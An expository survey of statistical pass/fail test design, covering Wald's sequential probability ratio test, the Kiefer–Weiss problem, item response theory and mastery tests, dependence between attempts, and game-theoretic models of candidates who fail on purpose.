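Backward induction starts from a last attempt, but many tests have no fixed limit. Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, solved a simple case in which the good type succeeds as often as the bad type fails. With even prior odds, the tester should stop when successes and failures differ by a set margin. If the success rates are 80% and 20%, and a wrong verdict is as bad as having to make 100 attempts, Heesen's formula gives a margin of three. The tester then reaches the right verdict 98.5% of the time, after an average of 4.8 attempts. More serious errors call for surprisingly little extra testing. If an error is no worse than having to make 100 attempts, the best margin never exceeds four, however reliable the attempts are.

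Heesen's rule is a case of the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester keeps testing until the likelihood ratio reaches an upper or a lower limit. Suppose good candidates succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 80%, and the tester wants to fail at most 5% of good candidates and pass at most 10% of bad ones. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9/0.8 = 9/8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.2 = 1/2.

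Wald derived his limits by adding up the probabilities of test histories. If the tester passes a candidate only when the ratio is at least U, every passing history is at least U times as probable for the good type as for the bad one. The good type's total pass rate is therefore at least U times the bad type's. The target pass rates are 95% and 10%, so Wald set U to 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The same argument for failing histories gives a lower limit of 0.05/0.90 = 1/18.

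After k successes in n attempts, the tester therefore passes the candidate if

k ln(9/8) − (n − k) ln 2 ≥ ln 9.5,

which rearranges to k ≥ 0.855n + 2.78. The tester fails the candidate if k ≤ 0.855n − 3.56. These are two parallel lines, and the tester goes on while the count lies between them.

| Attempts made | Fail at or below | Go on | Pass at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1–5 | – |
| 10 | 4 | 5–10 | – |
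| 20 | 13 | 14–19 | 20 |
| 50 | 39 | 40–45 | 46 |
| 100 | 81 | 82–88 | 89 |

A candidate can pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures. A failure again counts for more than a success, and it takes almost six successes to offset one failure.

Wald also approximated the test's average length. For the good type, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.0367 per attempt. The logarithm ends near ln 9.5 = 2.25 in 95% of tests and near −ln 18 = −2.89 in the other 5%, so its average final value is about 1.99. Dividing 1.99 by 0.0367 gives about 54 attempts. The same calculation for the bad type gives about 54. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need about 100 attempts.

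The approximation assumes that the test ends exactly at a limit. The last result usually takes the ratio past it, especially on the failing side, where each step is large. Xu and Mei, in *Optimal Robust Sequential Tests of Circular Nonconforming Probability*, point out that this can matter considerably when the allowed error rates are between 5% and 20%. There may be no SPRT for pass/fail data with exactly the chosen rates, and one that stays within them can have much lower error rates than the tester asked for, which makes the test longer. Xu and Mei suggest slightly adjusting the target error rates or the two named abilities, which also makes the test's properties easier to calculate.

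In Xu and Mei's example, an engineer measures where each shot lands but records only whether it hit a disc of a given size. Their main result is that if the engineer assumes nothing about how the shots scatter, no test that uses the exact positions can beat the pass/fail SPRT in the worst case. More precisely, no test with the same error limits has a smaller maximum expected length under either hypothesis, provided that some pass/fail SPRT attains those limits exactly. A test that assumes a normal distribution may need fewer shots, but its error rates can be much higher than intended if the assumption is wrong.

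### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer attempts on average for either of the two named types. This holds even against tests that use the order of results. Since the SPRT uses only the numbers of attempts and successes, a tester with two types in mind loses nothing by ignoring the order.

The proof treats the SPRT as a Bayes rule. For any prior chance g of a good candidate, strictly between 0 and 1, it is possible to choose losses for the two errors that make the given SPRT the best rule when each attempt costs the same. A rival with no larger error rates must then have at least as large a value of

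g × (expected length for the good type) + (1 − g) × (expected length for the bad type).

This holds for every such g, so letting g approach 1 shows that the rival can't be shorter for the good type, and letting it approach 0 shows the same for the bad type. Skibinsky's *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1963) filled some gaps in the original argument. One gap was a near-circular step. To prove that their rule was a Bayes rule, Wald and Wolfowitz needed to know that it would eventually stop. The obvious reason it stops is that it is an SPRT, but they had derived that from its being a Bayes rule.

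Coad's notes give a related lower bound. Any test with error rates of 5% and 10% must average at least 54.4 attempts for the 90% candidate and 53.5 for the 80% one. Wald's approximation gives the same numbers, so it is also a lower bound for every such test.

The theorem assumes that the tester can stop after any single attempt, but testers often run attempts in batches, since each batch may have its own set-up cost. Novikov (2022), in *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes*, computed optimal tests in which the results so far determine the size of the next batch. The best decisions still depend on the results through the likelihood ratio. However, Novikov knew of no guarantee that one test can minimise the expected cost for both types, so the tester may have to give up some savings for good candidates to get larger savings for bad ones.

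The more important restriction is that the theorem's guarantee covers only the two named abilities. If a candidate succeeds 85.5% of the time, the effects of its successes and failures balance out, so the likelihood ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. The ratio fluctuates until it reaches one of the limits by chance, which takes about 80 attempts on average by Wald's approximation. The test is therefore slowest for candidates between the two named abilities. It ends eventually with probability one, but no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough.

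### Candidates between the two named abilities

The *Kiefer–Weiss problem*, posed by Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss in 1957, is to find the test with the smallest *worst-case* expected length over all abilities, among tests that meet the two error limits. The limits still apply only at the named abilities, but the tester now wants to avoid a long expected length at any ability.

Testers usually solve a simpler problem first, choosing one ability p\* between the two named ones and minimising the expected length there. If the resulting test has its greatest expected length at p\*, it also solves the original problem. Any other test within the error limits takes at least as long on average at p\*, so its worst case can't be better.

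Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, carried this out for pass/fail data by backward induction. Write G, B and M for the probabilities of a single history with k successes in n attempts at the good ability, the bad ability and p\*. Let λ_G be the penalty for failing a good candidate and λ_B the penalty for passing a bad one. The smallest achievable total of penalties and testing costs from that point on is

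U(n, k) = min{ λ_B B, λ_G G, M + U(n + 1, k + 1) + U(n + 1, k) }.

The three terms correspond to passing the candidate, failing it and continuing the test. Each further attempt is weighted by M because the tester wants a short test at p\*. At the maximum length, only the first two terms remain. The program then varies p\* until the test's average length peaks at p\*, and varies the penalties until the error rates reach their targets.

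The count makes this calculation possible. For a test of up to 100 attempts, the calculation covers 5,151 combinations of attempts and successes, compared with about 2.5 × 10³⁰ full histories. *A Numerical Approach to Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing for Bernoulli Model* (2022) applies the same method to tests with more than two possible verdicts, such as a choice between several grades. The best stopping rule and the best verdict again depend only on the number of attempts and successes.

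For the simpler problem, Gary Lorden proved in 1980 that the best test always has a maximum length when p\* lies strictly between the named abilities, so requiring one does not exclude the best test. As a history grows, it becomes much less probable at one or both of the named abilities than at p\*. Eventually one of the penalty terms, λ_B B or λ_G G, must fall below M, the penalty for one more attempt, and the tester then does better to stop.

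Novikov and colleagues compared the optimal tests with the SPRT and with fixed-length tests. One comparison used success rates of 10% and 20%, which become 90% and 80% when successes and failures are exchanged. For tests whose two error rates are equal, the table gives the average length at p\*, which is about 86% after the exchange.

| Each error rate | Average length, optimal test | Average length, SPRT | Fixed length | Length that 99% of optimal tests stay within | Length that 99% of SPRTs stay within | Maximum length, optimal test |
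|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 107 | 135 | 205 | 410 | 308 |
| 1% | 199 | 259 | 272 | 364 | 1,007 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 364 | 583 | 479 | 592 | 2,280 | 721 |

At a 5% error rate, the SPRT is only about 12% longer on average than the optimal test. At 0.1%, it is 60% longer, and even a fixed-length test would use fewer attempts. The occasional very long test is a bigger problem. At this error rate, one SPRT in a hundred takes about 2,280 attempts or more, over three times the optimal test's maximum.

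In every case they tried, Novikov and colleagues found a p\* at which the average length peaked, so solving the simpler problem also solved the original one to within numerical precision. They doubted anyone would prove that this always works, even for pass/fail data. Testers who don't need the exact optimum can use Lorden's earlier *2-SPRT*. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, describes it as a way to shorten tests for candidates whose ability lies between the two named ones.

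Shorter tests in the middle may be less useful than they seem. Novikov and colleagues point out that a candidate at p\* passes about half the time, so the verdict there is no more useful than a coin toss. They give more weight to performance at the two named abilities, where the optimal tests also do well. When the two error rates are similar, a fixed-length test needs roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as many attempts as the optimal tests.

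## What if attempts differ in difficulty or affect one another?

Few tests repeat a single task. Suppose a passive candidate attempts two different tasks, A and B, and the result of one doesn't affect the other. A good candidate succeeds on each with probability 0.9. A bad candidate succeeds on A with probability 0.3 and on B with probability 0.8, so A distinguishes good candidates from bad ones far better than B does.

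| Result on A | Result on B | Probability, good type | Probability, bad type | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 0.81 | 0.24 | 3.38 |
| S | F | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| F | S | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| F | F | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

If good and bad candidates are equally likely, the tester should pass everyone who succeeds on A and ignore B. The pass rates are then 0.90 for good candidates and 0.30 for bad ones, a gap of 0.60. A tester who records only the number of successes can't tell a success on A from a success on B. Exactly one success is much more common among bad candidates (0.62 against 0.18), so the best threshold requires both successes. The pass rates are then 0.81 and 0.24, and the gap falls to 0.57.

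Adding task B has made this tester worse off. With A alone, a threshold of one success would have kept the gap at 0.60. A tester who remembers which result came from which task can't be made worse off by an extra free result, because they can ignore it.

The loss from using only the count is small at even odds, but it depends on the prior. If the chance of a good candidate is below 40% or above about 86%, the best rule of any kind is a threshold, so using only the count loses nothing. The loss peaks at a prior of about 77%, where the best rule earns 0.63 and the best threshold earns 0.57. The count does badly in the strong sense, because a threshold verdict that passes 90% of good candidates has to pass half of the candidates with one success, and so passes 55% of bad candidates instead of 30%.

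### Weighing each success

Let gᵢ and bᵢ be the chances that the good and bad types succeed on task i, and let xᵢ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When the results are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

C + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = log[gᵢ(1 − bᵢ) / (bᵢ(1 − gᵢ))].

The constant C is the score of a candidate who fails everything. Each success adds its own weight, which is 3.04 for task A and 0.81 for task B. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is still a threshold, but on this weighted score instead of the number of successes. The count can replace the score without losing information only if all the weights are equal.

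Tasks of different difficulty can have equal weights. Suppose good candidates succeed on an easy task 80% of the time and bad ones 40%, while on a hard task the rates are 60% and 20%. On both tasks, the odds of success are six times as high for good candidates as for bad ones, so the weights are the same. A candidate who solves only the easy task therefore gives the tester the same evidence as one who solves only the hard task.

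This holds only when both candidates have attempted both tasks. If each candidate attempts just one, a success has a likelihood ratio of 2 on the easy task and 3 on the hard task, because C differs between the tasks. A tester who gives different candidates different tasks therefore needs a different threshold for each set of tasks, even when the count is sufficient within every set.

### Item response theory

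Psychometricians have studied these weights in *item response theory*, which models the chance of a right answer as a function of a person's ability and the question's properties. In *A Comparison of Item Selection Methods and Stopping Rules*, Suen (2022) describes the three most widely used models for questions marked right or wrong. Here θ stands for ability and d for a question's difficulty.

| Model | How questions can differ | Log odds of a right answer | Summary that is sufficient for ability |
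|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch (one-parameter) | Difficulty | θ − d | The count |
| Two-parameter | Difficulty and discrimination a | 1.702a(θ − d) | The sum of a over the questions answered correctly |
| Three-parameter | Also the chance of a lucky guess | No such simple form | No fixed weighted score |

The last column follows from the formula for the weights. Each weight is the good type's log odds minus the bad type's. In the Rasch model the difficulty d cancels, so every weight equals the difference in ability. In the two-parameter model the weight is that difference times 1.702a, where a measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. These weights vary from question to question, but their ratios are the same for any pair of abilities, so one scoring formula works for every pair.

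If candidates can guess, those proportions are no longer fixed. Suppose each question has four options, and candidates know the answer with the probability given by the Rasch model and otherwise pick at random. Compare an easy question with d = 0 and a hard one with d = 3. For a tester comparing abilities 0 and 1, a success on the hard question carries 29% of the weight of a success on the easy one, because candidates this weak mostly get it right by luck. For abilities 3 and 4, the figure is 87%. The tester can still compute the right weights if there are only two types of candidate, but no single set of weights is right over a range of abilities.

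A tester who needs only two categories can do without an ability scale. Rudner (2009), in *Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory*, estimates each group's success rates from a pilot test of people whose status is already known, and assumes only that answers are independent within each group. In Rudner's example, masters answer three questions correctly with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and non-masters with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Only 20% of examinees are masters, so even someone who answers all three correctly has only a 44% chance of being a master. If both errors are equally serious, the tester should fail everyone, so a rule based only on the number of right answers does just as well. If half of all examinees were masters, the best rule would require a right answer to the first question and at least one other. Masters' pass rate would then exceed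 non-masters' by 0.312, compared with 0.294 under the best threshold, two right out of three.

### Why a threshold is still the best use of the count

In both examples, the best rule based on the count was a threshold, even though the count discarded useful information. A threshold is the best count-based rule whenever the results are independent given the type and the good type is at least as likely as the bad type to succeed on every task. The count then has a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that its probability under the good type, divided by its probability under the bad type, never falls as the count rises. For tasks A and B, the ratios for counts of zero, one and two are 0.07, 0.29 and 3.38.

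Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, gives a short proof based on each task's odds of success. The probability of exactly k successes is the probability of failing every task multiplied by Sₖ, which is found by multiplying the odds within each possible set of k tasks and adding the products. For two tasks with odds u and v, S₁ = u + v and S₂ = uv. The ratio S₂/S₁ = uv/(u + v) rises when either u or v rises. Ünlü shows that, for any number of tasks, Sₖ/Sₖ₋₁ never falls when the odds on any task rise. Moving from k − 1 successes to k therefore favours the candidate with the higher odds.

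Ünlü credits the theorem to Ghurye and Wallace in 1959. Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, concluded that the best way to sort people into two groups by their number of right answers is to use a cutoff. Huynh published a simpler proof in 1994, but Ünlü found a gap in it. The proof relies on an inequality that doesn't apply when two people differ on too few questions, such as one out of four, though the theorem still holds in that case.

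The proof compares two candidates at a time, so abilities don't need to lie on a single scale. One good candidate may be better at algebra and another at geometry. As long as every good type is at least as likely as every bad type to succeed on each task, the inequality holds for every pair, and adding the pairs extends it to any mixture of good and bad types. So for any prior, the best verdict that uses only the count is a threshold.

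### Mastery tests in education

Educational testers call a pass/fail exam a *mastery test*, and since the late 1960s they have tried to shorten such tests by stopping early. In 1969, Ferguson applied Wald's sequential test to students, assuming that a given student was as likely to answer one question correctly as any other.

Vos (2000), in *A Bayesian Procedure in the Context of Sequential Mastery Testing*, kept that assumption but added a loss for each question asked. Under that assumption, the count of right answers is exactly sufficient, so Vos could work backwards from the last question to find which counts should lead to a pass, a fail or another question. The prior treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, students needed a true rate of 60% to count as masters, and each kind of wrong verdict carried the same loss as 100 questions.

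Vos simulated 1,000 students to compare this rule with a fixed-length test and with Wald's test, which was set up to distinguish success rates of 50% and 70% with 10% error rates. In the table, "accuracy" is the correlation between the verdict and the student's true status.

| Maximum questions | Accuracy, fixed length | Average length, Wald's test | Accuracy, Wald's test | Average length, Vos's rule | Accuracy, Vos's rule |
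|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.652 | 8.6 | 0.584 | 5.8 | 0.610 |
| 25 | 0.787 | 14.5 | 0.723 | 9.5 | 0.620 |
| 50 | 0.718 | 17.4 | 0.718 | 11.2 | 0.692 |

Vos's rule always gave the shortest test but was usually somewhat less accurate. Vos interpolated between these figures to estimate that Wald's test would need 13.2 questions on average, and a fixed test 14.4, to match the accuracy that rule reached with 11.2.

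The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that ranking, because the simulation seems to have used two different standards. Under the question model Vos describes, a student exactly at the ability cutoff answers half the questions correctly, but the tests were set to pass students who could answer 60%. Even an endless test would then fail many students whom the simulation classed as masters, so its accuracy would be only about 0.72. The fixed test and Wald's test had already reached that level at 50 questions.

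Questions in real exams differ, and a tester who tracks every pattern of answers soon has too many to handle. Lewis and Sheehan (1990), in *Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test*, used the number of right answers despite these differences. Lewis, Sheehan and colleagues' patent on the method, *Computerized mastery testing system, a computer administered variable length sequential testing system*, describes how they applied it to a professional certification exam. They assembled six blocks of ten questions from a pool of 110, matching the blocks as closely as possible for content, difficulty and discrimination. Each candidate answered two to six blocks in random order, and after each block from the second onwards the computer decided whether to pass the candidate, fail them or continue.

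The patent illustrates such a test with hypothetical limits. After 20 questions, candidates with under 60% right fail and those with at least 85% pass. The limits narrow to 64% and 70% after 50 questions, and after 60 there is a single cutoff of 67%. A candidate with 16 right out of 20 (80%) therefore continues, and passes if the next block brings the total to 24 out of 30.

To set the limits for the certification exam, Lewis and colleagues assumed that every candidate had one of two abilities, and they used the probability of a candidate's score instead of the probability of the exact pattern of answers. Using only the score discards information about which questions the candidate answered correctly. This matters because the two-parameter model weights each question in proportion to its discrimination, which ranged from 0.17 to 1.63 in the six blocks. They therefore tested the limits on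 4,100 simulated candidates, 100 at each of 41 ability levels, and generated the answers from the three-parameter model using each question's own properties.

When the loss from passing a non-master was set at 100 blocks of testing and the loss from failing a master at 20, the tests averaged half the length of the full 60-question test, and error rates changed only slightly. When the loss from passing a non-master was set at 20 or 40 blocks instead, the shorter tests were noticeably less accurate. Lewis and Sheehan summarise their result as halving the length without sacrificing accuracy, which fits the 100-block setting best. Since the short and long tests both used the number of right answers, the comparison doesn't show how much a weighted score would have helped.

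The method also assumes that the blocks are interchangeable. Sheehan and Lewis (1992), in *Computerized mastery testing with nonequivalent testlets*, dropped this assumption and used data from the architect licensing exam to estimate separate cutoffs for every order in which a candidate might receive the blocks. If the resulting test performs much like the original, the tester can safely treat the blocks as equivalent. The calculation grows quickly, because a pool of ten blocks from which each candidate sees up to five has 30,240 possible orders.

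### Learning and drift

A candidate can also change during the test. Suppose a good candidate learns and succeeds with probability 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, while a bad candidate succeeds with probability 0.7 on both. Both average 1.4 successes, so the count is weak evidence of whether a candidate is good or bad.

| History | Probability, learner | Probability, bad type | Likelihood ratio |
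|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| SF | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| FS | 0.45 | 0.21 | 2.14 |
| FF | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

With even prior odds, the best verdict passes only candidates who fail and then succeed. It passes 45% of learners and 21% of bad candidates, for a payoff of 0.12. The best threshold verdict requires at least one success. It passes 95% of learners and 91% of bad candidates, for a payoff of 0.02.

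The weights explain why, if we treat each attempt as a separate task. A success on the second attempt has a weight of 1.35, but a success on the first has a weight of −0.85, because the learner starts out worse than the bad candidate. This also breaks the condition that makes a threshold the best use of the count. A rule that passes only candidates with exactly one success would earn 0.04, twice as much as any threshold.

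A learner who starts at 0.7, level with the bad candidate, and then improves to 0.9 is less of a problem. The first attempt has no weight, so the best rule looks only at the second, which the learner passes 90% of the time and the bad candidate 70%. The condition holds again, so the best use of the count is a threshold, here two successes. The learner meets it 63% of the time and the bad candidate 49%, a gap of 0.14 compared with 0.20 under the best rule.

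The count remains sufficient if practice multiplies every candidate's odds of success by the same factor. For example, if a first attempt multiplies the odds by 1.5, a good candidate's chance of passing rises from 80% to about 86% and a bad one's from 40% to 50%. The second attempt is then like an easier question in the Rasch model. The count is no longer sufficient if practice multiplies the odds of good and bad candidates by different factors.

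### When each result depends on the last

In all these examples, one result had no effect on the next for a candidate of a given type. Psychometricians call this *local independence*. As Suen notes, it usually fails when several questions concern the same reading passage, or when a later answer builds on an earlier one, and the tester may then overestimate the test's precision. In the extreme case, two questions always have the same result. If success on one favours a good candidate by 2 to 1, success on both still favours a good candidate by 2 to 1, but a tester who assumes independence will calculate 4 to 1.

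The result of an attempt can also depend on the previous result. Suppose a good candidate succeeds 80% of the time regardless of earlier results. A bad candidate also succeeds on 80% of attempts overall, but 90% of the time after a success and only 40% of the time after a failure. In four attempts, FFSS and SFSF both contain two successes and are equally probable for the good candidate, but FFSS is 13.5 times as probable as SFSF for the bad candidate. FFSS is therefore evidence for the bad candidate, with a good-to-bad likelihood ratio of 0.59, while SFSF is evidence for the good candidate, with a ratio of 8.

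The probability of a history for such a candidate is the probability of the first result multiplied by one factor for each later attempt. There are only four possible factors, because each attempt is a success or a failure and follows a success or a failure. The tester therefore needs only the first result and the number of times each of the four *transitions* occurs. For example, SFSS and SSFS begin with the same result and contain the same transitions in a different order, so they should receive the same verdict.

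An equivalent and simpler record consists of the first result, the number of successes, and the number of switches between success and failure. Order matters only through the first result and the number of switches. For ten attempts, this reduces 1,024 possible histories to 92 cases, compared with 11 if only successes are counted.

A tester who ignores the switches can lose most of the value of the test. With four attempts and even prior odds, the best rule passes 52% of good candidates and 23% of those who get stuck. The best threshold, at least two successes, passes 97% of good candidates and 89% of those who get stuck. Four straight successes count against a candidate here, because candidates who get stuck after failures also have longer runs of successes. They produce a perfect record 58% of the time, compared with 41% for good candidates.

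Test designers often try to prevent dependence between results instead of modelling it. Lewis and colleagues grouped questions into blocks, which let them check each block in advance for questions that affected one another and kept questions in different blocks further apart. They replaced several questions after this check. If dependence remains within blocks but not between them, a tester can treat each block as a single task with several possible scores and multiply the likelihood ratios of the block scores.

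## Is a threshold verdict still best when the candidate can fail on purpose?

The last three sections dealt with passive candidates, but a strategic one may fail on purpose. In Deb and Stewart's example, a job applicant pretends not to know the answer to one question to avoid more damaging follow-ups. They found that if the attempts are alike and effort is no burden to the candidate, a threshold verdict is still the best rule, and no candidate gains by failing on purpose under it.

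### Deb and Stewart's model

The number of attempts is fixed, and the candidate knows its own type. Before each attempt, the candidate privately chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1, then succeeds with probability a × p, where p is its ability on that task. Zero effort guarantees failure, and any level between 0 and 1 is equivalent to choosing at random between zero effort and full effort (a = 1). Both sides see each result, and earlier results don't change p.

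Deb and Stewart set the cost of every effort level to zero so that a candidate never slacks just to save effort. The candidate cares only about passing. The tester has the same payoffs as before, and must announce the rule before the first attempt and keep to it.

Suppose there is only one attempt, and the tester passes the candidate with probability s after a success and f after a failure. If s is greater than f, every type tries, and a candidate of ability p passes with probability f + p(s − f). If s is no greater than f, a candidate of any ability can pass with probability f by failing on purpose. The tester can therefore separate the types only by making s greater than f, and then no type fails on purpose.

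### What free failure does to odd rules

Suppose a good type has ability 0.8, a bad type has ability 0.4, and the tester passes candidates who succeed on exactly one of two attempts. If candidates always try, this rule passes the bad type more often than the good type, 48% of the time compared with 32%.

A strategic candidate that succeeds on the first attempt will deliberately fail the second, and one that fails the first will try to succeed on the second. The rule therefore passes any such candidate that succeeds at least once, with pass rates of 96% and 64%. With even prior odds, the tester's payoff rises from −0.08 to 0.16.

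With two attempts, there are 16 rules that don't use a random draw. When candidates are strategic, each of these rules is equivalent to a threshold verdict.

| Histories that pass | Number of rules | Pass rate at ability p | Good type (0.8) | Bad type (0.4) | Equivalent threshold verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never pass |
| SS only | 1 | p² | 0.64 | 0.16 | Two successes |
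| SF only; FS only; SS and SF; SS and FS | 4 | p | 0.80 | 0.40 | Two successes, or one with probability 1/2 |
| SF and FS; SS, SF and FS | 2 | 1 − (1 − p)² | 0.96 | 0.64 | At least one success |
| Any set that includes FF | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always pass |

Half of the rules pass a candidate with two failures, so anyone can pass by failing twice. A tester looking for improvement might pass only a failure followed by a success (FS), but then every candidate would fail the first attempt on purpose, and only the second attempt would test anything. With even odds, the best of the 16 rules requires two successes and earns 0.24. It is also the best rule when candidates always try.

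### Why trying is always optimal

Deb and Stewart's general result requires what they call *group monotonicity*, a condition from the last section. Each good type must be at least as likely as each bad type to succeed on every task when both try. If the tester repeats a single task, this means only that no bad type has higher ability than any good one.

Their Lemma 2 covers tests of any length that repeat a single task. Under group monotonicity, any test that is best against a candidate who always tries is also best against a strategic one, and full effort is optimal for every type. The tester therefore does exactly as well as if candidates couldn't fail on purpose.

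A rule that induces some types to fail on purpose might reveal something about them and so earn the tester more. This can happen when the tasks differ. In one of Deb and Stewart's examples, with three different tasks in a fixed order, such a rule earns 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the best rule under full effort. They prove by induction on the length of the test that such a rule can't earn more when there is only a single task.

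Deb and Stewart give a short proof of the part of the lemma about effort in Observation 2. They start with any rule that has the cutoff property, which leaves the verdict open only at exactly k\* successes. They fix any point in the test and any sequence of results for the attempts after the next one, then compare two histories that differ only in whether the next attempt succeeds.

Changing a failure to a success never makes the verdict worse. If the original history has fewer than k\* successes, the candidate already fails, so the verdict can't get worse. If it has k\* or more, the extra success takes the count above k\*, and the candidate passes for certain.

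After a success, the candidate can do whatever it would have done after a failure, with the same chances on each later attempt. Its chance of passing is therefore at least as high after a success as after a failure, and full effort makes success as likely as possible. This argument holds for every ability and at every point in the test, even if the verdict at exactly k\* depends on the order of results.

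Full effort is optimal, but it may not be the only optimal choice. Under "two out of three", a candidate that succeeds on the first two attempts has already passed and loses nothing by failing the third. The verdict is still correct, but a tester who also reports the number of successes as a measure of ability may understate it.

Deb and Stewart show that the threshold and full effort form an equilibrium here even if the tester chooses the verdict at the end instead of committing to a rule in advance. If every type tries, the tester wants to pass exactly those candidates who are more likely good than bad after the test, and the best threshold passes the same candidates.

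### Pay that depends only on the count

The order of outcomes also doesn't matter in an older result from economics, but for a different reason. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) studied how to pay a worker over many periods and found that the best pay is a linear function of how often each kind of outcome occurs. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the worker gets a fixed sum plus the same bonus for each success.

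*Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (Hellwig and Schmidt, 2001) sets out the version with separate periods. In each period, the worker chooses how likely each outcome is, and better odds take more effort. The cost of effort and the possible outcomes are the same in every period. The worker also has *constant absolute risk aversion*, meaning that money already earned doesn't change the worker's attitude to further gambles. The employer therefore faces the same problem in each period and does best by repeating the best one-period contract. Total pay then depends on how often each outcome occurred, not on when.

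Deb and Stewart note the resemblance, but the assumptions differ. Holmstrom and Milgrom study a worker with no hidden ability who finds effort costly and is paid by an employer that wants good results for their own sake. In Deb and Stewart's model, the tester wants only to learn the candidate's type. The candidate has a hidden ability, can exert effort at no cost and receives only a verdict.

Holmstrom and Milgrom partly attribute their result to workers' ability to exploit complicated pay rules, much as strategic candidates exploit odd verdicts. Hellwig and Schmidt point out that such manipulation plays no role in the version with separate periods. They introduce it in a model where the employer sees only total profit at the end and the worker can secretly destroy some of it. Pay that is linear in total profit is then approximately optimal if the periods are short.

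The two rules also give candidates different incentives, because linear pay rewards every success equally, while under a threshold a success can decide the verdict or have no effect on it, depending on the record so far. A tester could imitate linear pay by passing candidates with a probability equal to their share of successes, so that with three attempts each success adds 1/3 to the chance of passing. But the good type would then pass 80% of the time and the bad type 40%, giving the tester a payoff of 0.20 at even odds, compared with 0.272 under "two out of three".

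### How costly effort changes incentives

A candidate that would rather save effort will try only if the gain is large enough. Under "two out of three", success on the first attempt changes the verdict only if exactly one of the other two attempts succeeds, which has probability 2p(1 − p) if the candidate tries on both. Trying on the first attempt therefore raises the chance of passing by p × 2p(1 − p). The last column of the table gives the greatest effort at which the candidate will try on the first attempt, as a share of the value of passing, if every attempt takes the same effort.

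| Ability | Chance that the first attempt is decisive | Gain from trying on it | Highest cost at which the candidate tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.064 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.192 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.256 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.47 |

Very able candidates gain little from trying on the first attempt, because they will probably succeed on both later attempts anyway. If only the first attempt takes effort, with a disutility of 0.1, candidates with abilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 all try on it, but the candidate with ability 0.95 does not. That candidate's pass rate then falls from 99% to 90%.

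If trying lowers the candidate's payoff by 0.1 on every attempt, however, the most able candidate tries from the start. Not trying on the first attempt would save it only about 0.15 attempts' worth of effort on average, because an early success usually lets it relax on the third. So a very able candidate has the least reason to try at first only when effort lowers its payoff more on early attempts than on later ones. When the reduction is the same throughout, the least able candidates are the first to give up.

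Studies of students disagree about how much people respond to thresholds. Oettinger (2002), in *The Effect Of Nonlinear Incentives On Performance*, modelled an economics course with a few fixed grade boundaries. The model predicts that students who care about grades will finish just above a boundary, and the course data showed students clustering there. But Grant and Green (2013), in *Grades as incentives*, tested five predictions about thresholds and study effort in a range of courses at two universities and rejected all five. Students with the most to gain from extra study did no better in their exams.

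### When order matters again

Costly effort can help the tester by discouraging bad candidates. Suppose each attempt costs 0.125, good candidates have ability 0.8, bad candidates have ability 0.4, and the two are equally likely. The best threshold always passes three successes and passes two with probability 0.8 (to two decimal places). If a bad candidate tried, its best plan would give it a 20.48% chance of passing, at an expected cost of 20.50% of the value of passing, so it doesn't try at all. A good candidate tries throughout and passes 82% of the time. The tester earns 0.41, compared with 0.272 under the best rule when effort is free.

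But the tester can do better by using the order of results. Suppose the tester always passes FSS and leaves the other verdicts unchanged. A bad candidate that fails the first attempt would still give up, because its chance of two straight successes is only 16% and the expected effort cost is 17.5%. A good candidate still tries throughout, and its pass rate rises to 84.5%, which gives the tester a payoff of 0.42. Lemma 2 therefore doesn't extend to costly effort, because histories with the same numbers of successes and failures can require different amounts of effort. The tester can reward a late recovery without tempting bad candidates to try.

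This rule works only if the tester commits to it. Bad candidates give up under it, so a single success proves that a candidate is good. A tester who could choose the verdict afterwards would therefore pass anyone with a success, and bad candidates would then start trying.

A more precise test can also encourage the wrong candidates to try harder. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) examines a model in which the result is a noisy measure of effort, and effort is easier for more able candidates. As the test becomes more precise, more types of candidate switch from low to high effort. If the types that switch are bad ones, the tester can be worse off.

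In other models, a bad candidate can make itself look good. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes a model by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which the candidate can falsify the test's inputs, at some loss to itself. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who can hire or fire a worker at any time during a probation period. A bad worker can produce exactly the same results as a good one by making an effort it would rather avoid, so the employer learns something only if bad workers choose not to make that effort. This limits how informative the test can be, because a very informative test would make imitation worthwhile. In Deb and Stewart's model, by contrast, a bad candidate's ability limits its success rate even when it tries its hardest, so the tester wants everyone to try.

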